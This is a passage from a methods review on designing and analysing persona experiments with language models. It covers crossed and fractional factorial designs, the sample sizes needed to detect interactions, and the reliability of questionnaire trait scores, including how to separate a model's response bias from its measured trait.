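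In a second stage of *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a preset personality changes the effect of a situation, using only GPT-4o-mini. Their questionnaire scores each trait from 12 to 60. When the model had no preset personality, a divorce lowered its extraversion by 10.3 points. When the traits were preset high, extraversion fell by only 3.28 points, and when they were preset low, it rose by 0.67. Someone who had measured the two factors separately would have predicted a fall of 10.3 points in every case. With the low preset, extraversion was about 20.9 before the divorce, so the predicted score would have been about 10.6, which is below the scale's minimum.

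The cause of the interaction is less clear. Every location, from a bar to a workplace, lowered conscientiousness a little in the high presets and raised it a little in the low ones, so any extra text may pull a preset towards the middle. Another possible cause is that the second questionnaire, unlike the first, came with the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. A control condition that repeats the test with the earlier scores but no new situation would help separate these explanations.

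Testing one factor at a time is enough when the question is about one factor. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas that each set a single attribute, such as a name, a favourite colour or a level of education, and compared the results with those from the same models without a persona. They found that irrelevant details could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, but this design could not show whether a name still matters when the persona is also an expert.

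Changing one factor at a time also uses calls inefficiently. With five two-level factors, the plan has a baseline and five altered conditions, and each comparison uses only two of the six. If the test includes every combination of levels, each comparison uses all the calls, half with the factor at one level and half at the other. With calls divided equally among conditions, the one-at-a-time plan needs three times as many calls to estimate each effect with the same precision.

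### Crossed and nested factors

Two factors are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. In the refund example, the persona cue is crossed with the situation type, since the assistant chats and negotiates both with and without the cue. Scenarios are nested in situation types, because a dispute over a faulty kettle is always a negotiation. Wordings are nested in cue levels, because each wording belongs to only one cue level.

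Bhattacharjee and colleagues used both nesting and crossing. They wrote 3,298 user messages, each for one combination of subject, pressure tactic, stakes and openness, so the messages are nested in those combinations. They then placed the same messages after different personalisation contexts, so messages are crossed with contexts. Their comparison of contexts is therefore more reliable than their comparison of tactics, because a difference between flattery and hostility may come from the particular messages written for each.

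Nesting also determines what counts as an independent observation. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested self-interested behaviour with 30 questions, each phrased six ways. Kaplan counted these as 30 independent units rather than 180, because a model that misreads one paraphrase will probably misread the others.

Experimenters should cross scenarios with persona cues whenever possible, using the same scenarios in every persona condition. Some negotiations invite more small talk than others, and if the extraverted assistant received more of those, the cue would seem stronger than it is. When both assistants receive the same scenarios, the experimenter can subtract one score from the other within each scenario, which cancels anything that raises both equally. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact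 of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, gave open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters identical inputs under a baseline and ten personas.

Comparing models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers can make much smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. If we compare only their overall averages, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

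### Order, fresh contexts and fixed versions

Pairing cancels differences between scenarios but not changes in the service over time. If all the calls without the cue run before the calls with it, any change in the service in between will look like an effect of the cue. Shuffling the calls across conditions spreads such changes over all of them. The order of questionnaire items and answer options needs shuffling too.

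Scores can vary even when the model is unchanged. Kaplan ran the same version of Qwen3.5-9B on several server instances, and its scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points. To measure noise, Kaplan also collected every answer twice and compared the two sets, whose true difference is zero. Their self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. Any crossed experiment can include such a check with little extra work by running one condition twice under two labels. An apparent interaction no bigger than the gap between the duplicates is weak evidence of a real one.

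Unless conversation history is itself a factor, each call should start in a fresh context. Otherwise, a model that has just played an introvert may carry some of that role into the next condition. Programs that call a model directly usually start afresh by default, but consumer chat services may not. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT's temporary chats to stop one conversation from affecting the next.

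The model version must stay fixed as well. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, which OpenAI could point to a newer version at any time. They found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. A dated name is safer but may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes eight runs with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May 2026 and eight more in June. The main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked the protocol and the model name and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. An undetected software fault could also produce eight exact zeros, so the result is only weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model. Either cause would ruin an experiment that ran one persona in May and another in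 June. With an open model, the experimenter can keep a copy of the weights.

A model's version includes its settings as well as its name. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's self-interest score was indistinguishable from that of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. The reasoning setting, the temperature and any hidden instructions therefore need to stay the same in every condition or be treated as separate factors.

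Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers less random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this to reduce noise unless the low temperature is itself of interest. A persona that jokes in 60 per cent of its replies to a scenario might joke in all of them at temperature zero, and one that jokes in 40 per cent might joke in none. Each persona's samples would then agree perfectly, but the difference between the personas would have grown from 20 percentage points to 100.

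### How conditions multiply

Suppose the refund experiment has three persona cues (high, low and absent), two goals, two emotional tones and two levels of stakes, and that half the conditions include a notice that this is a test. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 conditions. With 20 scenarios per condition and five samples per scenario, the experiment takes 4,800 calls. Each new two-level factor doubles the number of calls.

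Bhattacharjee and colleagues crossed five subjects, seven tactics and two further factors, one with two settings and the other with three, giving 210 combinations with about 16 messages each. Yu and colleagues defined 244 personality settings, covering every combination of three levels on five traits plus one with no preset. Running all of them in a baseline and 12 contexts would take 3,172 conditions. Asking 60 questionnaire items one at a time in three runs of each condition would require 570,960 calls.

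A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the important effects remain separable. Take five two-level factors: persona cue, goal, tone, stakes and test notice. A full design has 2⁵ = 32 conditions. To run half of them, label the two levels of each factor −1 and +1, use all 16 combinations of the first four factors, and set the fifth by multiplication:

notice = cue × goal × tone × stakes

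For example, an agreeable cue (+1), a goal of settling the claim (+1), an angry user (+1) and low stakes (−1) multiply to −1, so that condition includes no test notice.

Running only half of the conditions makes some effects indistinguishable. To estimate the interaction between cue and goal, the analyst compares the conditions where cue × goal is +1 with those where it is −1. In this half of the design, cue × goal always equals tone × stakes × notice, so the estimate also contains the three-factor interaction of tone, stakes and notice. Each main effect is also mixed with a four-factor interaction. If these higher-order interactions are negligible, the 16 conditions allow separate estimates of 16 quantities: the overall average, the five main effects and the ten two-factor interactions.

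Cutting the number of runs further is risky when the experiment is meant to measure interactions. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes a test of a chemical product's stability with four factors in eight runs. The design separates main effects from two-factor interactions, but it can't separate those interactions from each other within pairs. For example, the interaction between the first and second factors is confounded with the one between the third and fourth. In a persona experiment whose factors were cue, goal, tone and stakes, the cue-goal interaction would be confounded with the tone-stakes interaction. If a user's anger had a larger effect when a lot of money was involved, the analysis could show an interaction between persona cue and goal that does not exist.

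Testing five factors in eight conditions is worse, because some main effects then can't be told apart from two-factor interactions. The handbook of the statistics company SAS warns that such designs offer no protection against interactions and, if resources allow, recommends designs that keep all two-factor interactions separate. Persona cues often have three levels, which the multiplication trick above does not handle. Connor and Young's *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* lists 39 ready-made designs for this case, covering five to ten factors.

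However, using fewer conditions does not always reduce the number of calls needed. In a balanced two-level design, the precision of a two-factor interaction estimate depends on the total number of calls, so a thousand calls spread over 32 conditions give about the same precision as a thousand spread over 16. Testing only a fraction of the combinations saves a lot of work in a factory, where each new combination may mean resetting a machine, but with a language model it may save only changing a sentence in a template. Fractions are most useful when someone has to write and check new scenarios for each condition, or when every condition is a long conversation.

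### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a balanced two-by-two experiment makes *N* independent calls, and scores within a condition have standard deviation σ. The main effect of the cue is the difference between two averages, each over *N*/2 calls. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines four averages, each over only *N*/4 calls:

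√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many calls. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), and stresses that the 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. The general multiple is (2 × main effect / interaction)². The first three rows below use Gelman's examples, and the last uses the invented extraverted assistant.

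| Effect in situation A | Effect in situation B | Main effect | Size of interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 times |

If a cue has opposite effects in two situations, the interaction is easier to detect than the main effect.

An experiment that is too small may miss an interaction or exaggerate its size. Gelman gives the example of a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting its main effect. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the study has about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. When the study does detect it, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only exaggerated estimates are large enough to be statistically significant. We should therefore expect a persona-situation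 interaction that was reported because it was significant in a small experiment to shrink when others repeat the experiment.

Many experimenters start from a result in a single situation, and they need a different calculation. Suppose 100 conversations, half with the cue and half without, were just enough to detect its effect, and the next experiment adds a negotiation as a second situation. If negotiating removes the cue's effect, the new experiment needs 400 conversations to detect the interaction with the same power. If negotiating weakens the effect by 70 per cent, it needs 800, according to the methodology blog Data Colada.

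### More scenarios or more samples

The calculation so far treats every call as independent, but we can learn a lot from 50 replies to the same kettle dispute about that dispute and only a little about negotiations in general. This matters more when the cue's effect varies more between scenarios.

Let there be *J* scenarios for each situation type, and *K* samples for each persona in each scenario. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the cue's true effect across scenarios of one type, and *s* the standard deviation of scores when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The squared standard error of the interaction then follows in three steps:

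1. In one scenario, the measured effect of the cue is an average of *K* scores minus another average of *K* scores. As an estimate of the typical effect for that situation type, it has variance *t*² + *s*²/*K* + *s*²/*K*, or *t*² + 2*s*²/*K*.
2. Averaging over *J* independent scenarios divides this by *J*.
3. The interaction subtracts the average effect in one situation type from that in the other. Their scenarios are different, so the variances add:

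squared standard error = 2(*t*² + 2*s*²/*K*)/*J*

The first two steps match Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions, with the two personas in place of the models.

This example assumes *t* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.6 on the judge's 1-to-5 scale and a budget of 1,000 calls. A design with two personas, two situation types, *J* scenarios and *K* samples uses 4*JK* calls, so *JK* must equal 250. The last column shows the smallest interaction that the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, which is roughly 2.8 standard errors.

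| Scenarios per type (*J*) | Samples per persona and scenario (*K*) | Standard error | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

With five scenarios per type, the standard error would be 0.25 even with infinitely many samples, because *K* does not affect the *t*² term. The figure of 0.74 is also somewhat optimistic, since the analyst has to estimate the spread between scenarios from only five of each type.

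An analyst who treated all 1,000 calls as independent would calculate 4 × 0.6/√1000, or about 0.08, for every row of the table. For the first row, that understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.5. Errors of this size occur in practice. When Miller reanalysed a reading test in which many questions shared a passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a correction for this problem and a calculator for planning sample sizes.

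The figure of 0.08 is correct if the claim concerns only the ten scenarios in the experiment, because the differences between them are then no longer a source of error and *t*² drops out of the formula. The US standards institute NIST draws the same distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. A company that will only ever run the same ten scripted dialogues can use 0.08, but a paper about how personas behave in negotiations needs the larger figure that includes *t*².

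The table favours one sample per scenario because it counts only calls. Scenarios also take time to write and check. If preparing one costs as much as *c* calls, the best number of samples is

*K* = (*s*/*t*) × √*c*

With *s*/*t* = 1.5 and a scenario that costs the same as 10 calls, this gives about five samples per scenario. If a scenario costs the same as 100 calls, it gives 15. Taking at least two is useful in any case, because one sample per scenario is not enough to separate variation between scenarios from the model's randomness.

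### Using a pilot to set the numbers

Published studies disagree about whether repeated sampling is a good use of model calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls for more questions and then for more prompt wordings. Wang, however, found that random variation in the answers is usually larger than variation between questions, so averaging repeated answers helps considerably.

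Messing estimated a model's score, which depends heavily on whether the test happens to contain hard questions, while Wang estimated the difference between two models on the same questions, where much of the effect of difficulty cancels. A persona-situation interaction resembles Wang's case because it is also built from paired differences. But a persona's effect may vary more between two negotiations than the gap between two similar models varies between programming problems, so *t* has to be estimated from data on the personas and scenarios in question.

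A pilot can supply an estimate of *t*. Suppose the experimenter runs 20 negotiation scenarios with five samples per persona and finds a variance of 0.36 (*s* = 0.6) between repeated scores for the same prompt and a variance of 0.30 in the measured effect of the cue across scenarios. Sampling noise accounts for 2 × 0.36/5 = 0.144 of the 0.30, which leaves about 0.16 for *t*², so *t* is about 0.4. By the formula, detecting an interaction of 0.2 with five samples per persona in each scenario would take about 120 scenarios per type and 2,400 calls. Twenty scenarios give only a rough estimate of *t*, so it is prudent to plan for a somewhat larger value.

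The pilot should also include several wordings of the cue. If the interaction varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3, this variation adds 0.3²/*W* to the squared standard error, where *W* is the number of wordings. In the design with 50 scenarios and five samples, using a single wording raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.32, which loses the benefit of having so many scenarios. Five wordings bring it down to 0.17 and ten to 0.15. Using five wordings requires no extra calls, because the five samples for each scenario can each use a different one. Five is a reasonable starting point, and more are worthwhile if the interaction differs between wordings in the pilot. A wording that shifts the score equally in both situation types doesn't affect the interaction, because the shift cancels out.

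Pilots can also show what to leave out. In a safety benchmark that rated replies by four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1), Messing traced less than 0.5 per cent of the variance to the wording of the prompt and 43.8 per cent to the choice of judge model. Using three wordings and three judges cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost of the original design. Crossing five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that wording may matter more for persona cues than it did in this benchmark, so an experimenter should run a pilot before copying Messing's allocation.

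## Reliability and response bias in questionnaire scores

More scenarios and samples make an average more precise, but they cannot remove an error that every run shares. Questionnaires, the usual source of trait scores for language models, are prone to one such error, in which a model favours the high end of the rating scale regardless of a statement's content. If a persona cue strengthens this tendency, the trait score can rise even if the trait has not changed.

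### How a model takes a questionnaire

A Big Five questionnaire consists of short statements, or items, each assigned to one trait. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, while the IPIP-NEO-300 has 300, with 60 for each trait. Respondents usually rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

To give a questionnaire to a language model, the experimenter turns each item into a prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from three parts, in this order: a preamble telling the model to match a short description of a person, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli; the item, such as "I value cooperation over competition"; and the rating scale. In a persona experiment, the persona cue replaces the description.

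The experimenter can read a model's answer from its text or from the probabilities it assigns to the five options. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked each item 30 times at a temperature of 1. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, the average of the 30 answers correlated at .999 with the probability-weighted average. With such models, reading the probabilities once can replace many repetitions.

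Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer replaces each reverse-keyed answer with 6 minus that answer. A model that answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second gets 4 and 4, an average of 4. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, an average of 3. Its answers contradict each other, but it gets the same score as a model that answers 3 to both.

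Models sometimes give no usable answer to a questionnaire item. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, and 13.3 per cent of items went unanswered even with up to five attempts per item. The rate ranged from 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Items about extraversion and emotional stability were among those most often left unanswered.

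Researchers treat these gaps differently. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining valid answers, which changes which questions the score is based on. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) recorded a 3 for each gap, which pulls the score towards the middle. Both choices can create a false persona effect if the cue changes how often the model answers, as the persona sentences did in PsyAgentBench's favouritism task.

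### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that is consistent rather than noise, for a stated kind of repetition. *Internal consistency* concerns repetition across items. If ten items all measure extraversion, respondents who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that vary by the same amount and have an average correlation of *r*,

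α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula for alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of situations. Ten items with an average inter-item correlation of .30 give an alpha of .81, and researchers generally accept anything above .70. But 60 items with an average correlation of only .10 give .87, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even though its items have little in common.

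Alpha measures how closely the items rise and fall together, but it does not identify the cause. It also depends on the respondents. Calculating correlations requires many of them, so researchers have used either many models or one model with many personas. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) omits alpha because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. In an experiment that compares personas within one model, the relevant alpha is the one calculated across personas, and an alpha calculated across different models is weak evidence of its value.

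*Repeat reliability* is the agreement between scores when the same model answers the same questionnaire again in the same condition. At temperature zero, it can be close to perfect simply because the model produces the same text each time. Even at higher temperatures, it does not show whether a different wording would give the same score.

Testing stability under rewording and reordering covers part of that gap. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then counted how many answers stayed the same after small changes. Consistency was acceptable when they rephrased the items or changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". It fell sharply when they listed the answer options in reverse order, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Even if a model passed all these tests, its stable score might still measure something other than the trait.

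*Validity* is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on a valid test should correlate with scores on another test of the same trait (convergent validity), correlate less with scores on tests of other traits (discriminant validity), and relate to outcomes that theory connects with the trait (criterion validity). If the other tests are also questionnaires, good results don't establish that the model behaves as its answers describe, which the next section covers.

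### Separating trait from bias

Survey researchers have long studied acquiescence, the tendency to agree with assertions regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the size of this bias in people is about 10 per cent. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree both with items describing an extravert and with items describing an introvert.

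Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, studied response bias in both directions, since a model may also favour low numbers. They describe an answer *x* to one item as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the middle of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), *θ* is the respondent's trait level, *b* is the response bias and *ε* is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. (It is unrelated to the number of items in the formula for alpha.) Changing the trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas changing the bias moves them in the same direction. This makes it possible to estimate both:

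1. Average the raw answers to the forward-keyed items. Apart from noise, this average is *F* = *θ* + *b*.
2. Average the raw answers to the reverse-keyed items, without recoding them. This average is *R* = 6 − *θ* + *b*.
3. Half the difference gives the trait: estimated *θ* = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2.
4. Half the sum gives the bias: estimated *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3.

The model that answered 4 to both neuroticism items has an estimated trait level of 3 and a bias of +1. The model that answered 3 to both has the same estimated trait level and no bias. Sühr and colleagues' earlier measure of agreement is exactly twice this bias estimate, so their figures of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75 points.

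Meyer and colleagues then asked which component makes respondents differ from one another. If people differ mainly in neuroticism, those with a high *F* should have a low *R*, giving a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in bias, the same respondents should have high values of both, giving a positive one. Assuming that trait and bias are independent and ignoring noise, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

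bias share = (1 + correlation between *F* and *R*) / 2

The researchers gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 models at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh context. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent between models. On neuroticism, for example, the correlation was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9 and 84 per cent.

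Five of the models gave every item the same number. Without them, the correlations were still between +.55 and +.74. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation changed the correlations by no more than .08, so the result did not come from models misreading negatives either.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased, and the relation with size was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice that of people on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and the panel does not include the strongest models of December 2026.

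These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not mean that 81 to 90 per cent of any one model's score is bias. A share can be high because biases vary a lot or because trait levels vary little. If developers have trained most assistants to be similarly friendly and careful, even moderate differences in bias will account for most of the variation in scores. The formula also leaves out other response habits, such as preferring the middle or the extremes of the scale.

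The same study shows how bias can produce a high alpha. Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 scales and tasks measuring personality or risk-taking. Among models, the average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 among people). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between .85 and .96, which would normally be taken as excellent reliability. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was close to zero. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because each model's bias was fairly stable.

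### A cue that changes only the bias

Suppose an experimenter tests two versions of the extraversion cue with a questionnaire of eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items. All the numbers are invented.

| | *F* | *R* | Ordinary score | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.24 | 3.3 | −0.1 |
| Cue A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.84 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| Cue B | 3.8 | 2.0 | 3.84 | 3.9 | −0.1 |

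For cue A, the ordinary score is (8 × 4.2 + 2 × (6 − 3.6)) / 10 = 3.84. Both cues raise the score by 0.60, but only cue B makes the model's self-description more extraverted. With cue A, the model agrees more with every kind of statement, including the claim that it is quiet around strangers.

The distortion depends on the proportion of reverse-keyed items, *p*. Substituting *F* and *R* into the scoring rule gives

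ordinary score = *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*

When 20 per cent of the items are reverse-keyed, 60 per cent of any change in bias enters the score, so cue A's bias shift of 1.0 raises the score by 0.60. When half the items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels and the ordinary score equals the trait estimate. All of the bias enters the score when every item is forward-keyed.

Bias can also create a false interaction. If cue A increases agreement in a chat but not in a negotiation, the ordinary scores will have an interaction of −0.60 even though the trait estimate is 3.3 in all four conditions. An agreeableness cue seems especially likely to cause this, because a persona described as warm and cooperative may be more inclined to agree with the questionnaire items.

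Experimenters should therefore calculate the trait and bias estimates in every condition, test both for effects of the cue and the situation, and report *F* and *R* so that others can check the estimates. The formulas work with any mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but balanced questionnaires give less noisy trait estimates. With eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, the noise variance of the trait estimate is more than one and a half times as large as with five of each. Both estimates are also inaccurate when answers saturate at 1 or 5.

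For questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the rating scale for half the items, but they have not tested this. Reversing the scale for all items did not help in their data.

Meyer and colleagues found that bias dominates the differences between models, but they tested each model in its default state, without persona cues, so they did not establish that the shifts caused by such cues are also bias. A cue that describes a trait in plain words might well move the trait estimate far more than it moves the bias.

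### Evidence for reliable scores

The strongest evidence that persona-driven scores can be reliable comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). The study tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. It combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the rating scale to simulate 1,250 respondents per model. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity.

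Models trained to follow instructions gave far more reliable scores than base models, which have only learned to continue text. The reliability measures for Flan-PaLM 62B all averaged in the mid to high .90s, while alpha for its base version ranged from −.55 to .67. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. Scores for matching traits correlated more strongly than scores for different traits, by about .50 on average. A general tendency to agree would have raised both kinds of correlation, so it is a poor explanation for the gap. In the larger instruction-trained models, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression, much as it does in people.

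These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues because the respondents were different. Serapio-García and colleagues compared simulated people within one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared models with no persona. The same questionnaire can reliably distinguish personas but not models. The comparison of simulated people is more relevant to an experiment on persona cues.

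Serapio-García and colleagues also requested nine levels of each trait directly, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested level correlated at .80 or more with the IPIP-NEO score. Between 40 and 60 per cent of this questionnaire's items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so at most a fifth of any change in bias can carry over into the score. The large shifts in the bigger models' scores are therefore unlikely to be mainly bias, but they may show only that a model told to be "talkative" will agree that it is talkative.

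Sühr and colleagues found a reason to doubt high reliability figures even when personas supply the variation. They gave 100 personas the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, and alpha averaged at least .90 for GPT-4 and .85 for Llama 2. They then tested whether the answers grouped into the expected traits, using an index of fit on which .95 is acceptable. A model of all five traits reached .58 at best for GPT-4, but human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short, at .71. The difference was clearer when the researchers divided each trait into its three narrower facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. This raised the fit for people to .90 but lowered it for GPT-4 from .78 to .55. GPT-4's answers within a trait were consistent, but they lacked the finer structure of human answers.

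More recent models also have repeatable profiles without any persona. Shao and colleagues gave their seven questionnaires, with a total of 157 items, to two Claude 4.5 models, two GPT-5.4 models, two Gemini 2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered five times in English and five times in Chinese. A classifier trained on some of the runs used the answers in a new run to identify which of the nine models had produced it. It was correct 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. Using only which items were left unanswered, it was correct 67 to 78 per cent of the time.

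A stable response bias would also help to identify a model, so identifying models from their scores does not show that they have different traits. Shao and colleagues describe the profiles as behavioural signatures and do not claim that the models' traits differ. They also kept the items in a fixed order and sent each as a separate request, which removed one likely source of variation.

Response bias does not explain all the differences between models. In *Machine individuality* (2026), Kriegmair and Wulff had models rate words on 14 qualities, including morality and emotional tone. After removing what the models had in common and each model's general preference for high or low ratings, they traced between 4.8 and 34.0 per cent of the variance to particular models' reactions to particular words. These reactions are closer to the if-then patterns of the summer camp studies than to a broad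 trait.

### Unstable answers and merging traits

Changing the order of the questions can reduce this repeatability. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), introduced PERSIST, a test of how much questionnaire answers vary. They gave open models the questions in 250 different orders, at temperature zero and with earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation. The standard deviation of answers to the same question was typically above 0.3 on a 5-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, although larger models were more consistent.

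That figure applies to individual questions. If the answers to ten items varied independently by 0.3, their average would vary by only about 0.1. But one early answer may influence many later ones, and Tosato and colleagues found that reordering questions could shift trait scores considerably. Asking each item in a fresh context removes this influence. It does not reduce the variation caused by wording, and in the four largest models tested, paraphrasing questions produced significantly more variation than reordering them.

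The personas also differed in consistency. A Buddhist monk persona gave more consistent answers than the default assistant, while a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia gave less consistent ones. An experiment with the same number of runs for each persona may therefore measure some personas more precisely than others. Step-by-step reasoning made answers more variable in gpt-oss, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, which is another reason to keep reasoning settings the same across conditions. Rewriting the items to suit language models, for example by replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", did not significantly change stability.

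In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested whether Big Five scores distinguish models at all. They gave an adapted questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. This need not contradict Shao and colleagues' result, because a classifier can combine small, repeatable differences across 157 items, and many of those differences disappear when the items are averaged into five traits.

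Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. A comparison of base models with versions trained to be assistants suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. If some models present themselves more favourably than others, they will seem more agreeable, conscientious and less neurotic all at once.

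Reverse-keyed items do not remove the distortion caused by flattering answers. A model giving the most flattering answers will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is rude, and both answers raise its agreeableness score. One remedy is to measure all five traits even when the cue targets one. If a cue for agreeableness also raises conscientiousness and lowers neuroticism by similar amounts, it may have changed how favourably the model describes itself in general. Zierahn and colleagues found that the traits merge across models, but a separate test is needed to show whether they also merge across personas within one model.

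### Do human traits apply to language models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that comparing two groups' questionnaire scores requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that respondents with the same trait level should answer in the same way whichever group they belong to. Without it, a score of 4 on extraversion may mean something different for a person than for a model. The requirement also applies between conditions of a persona experiment. If the response to "I like to go to parties" reflects sociability when the model plays a human character, but the model remarks that it has no body when it plays an assistant, the scores from the two conditions are not comparable.

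It is also unclear what counts as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one individual, while Serapio-García and colleagues treated a model as a population from which prompts draw simulated people. Psychologists studying humans do not have to make this choice. It affects what a trait could be, because a model's own traits should persist whatever character it plays, while a simulated person's traits should disappear when the prompt is removed.

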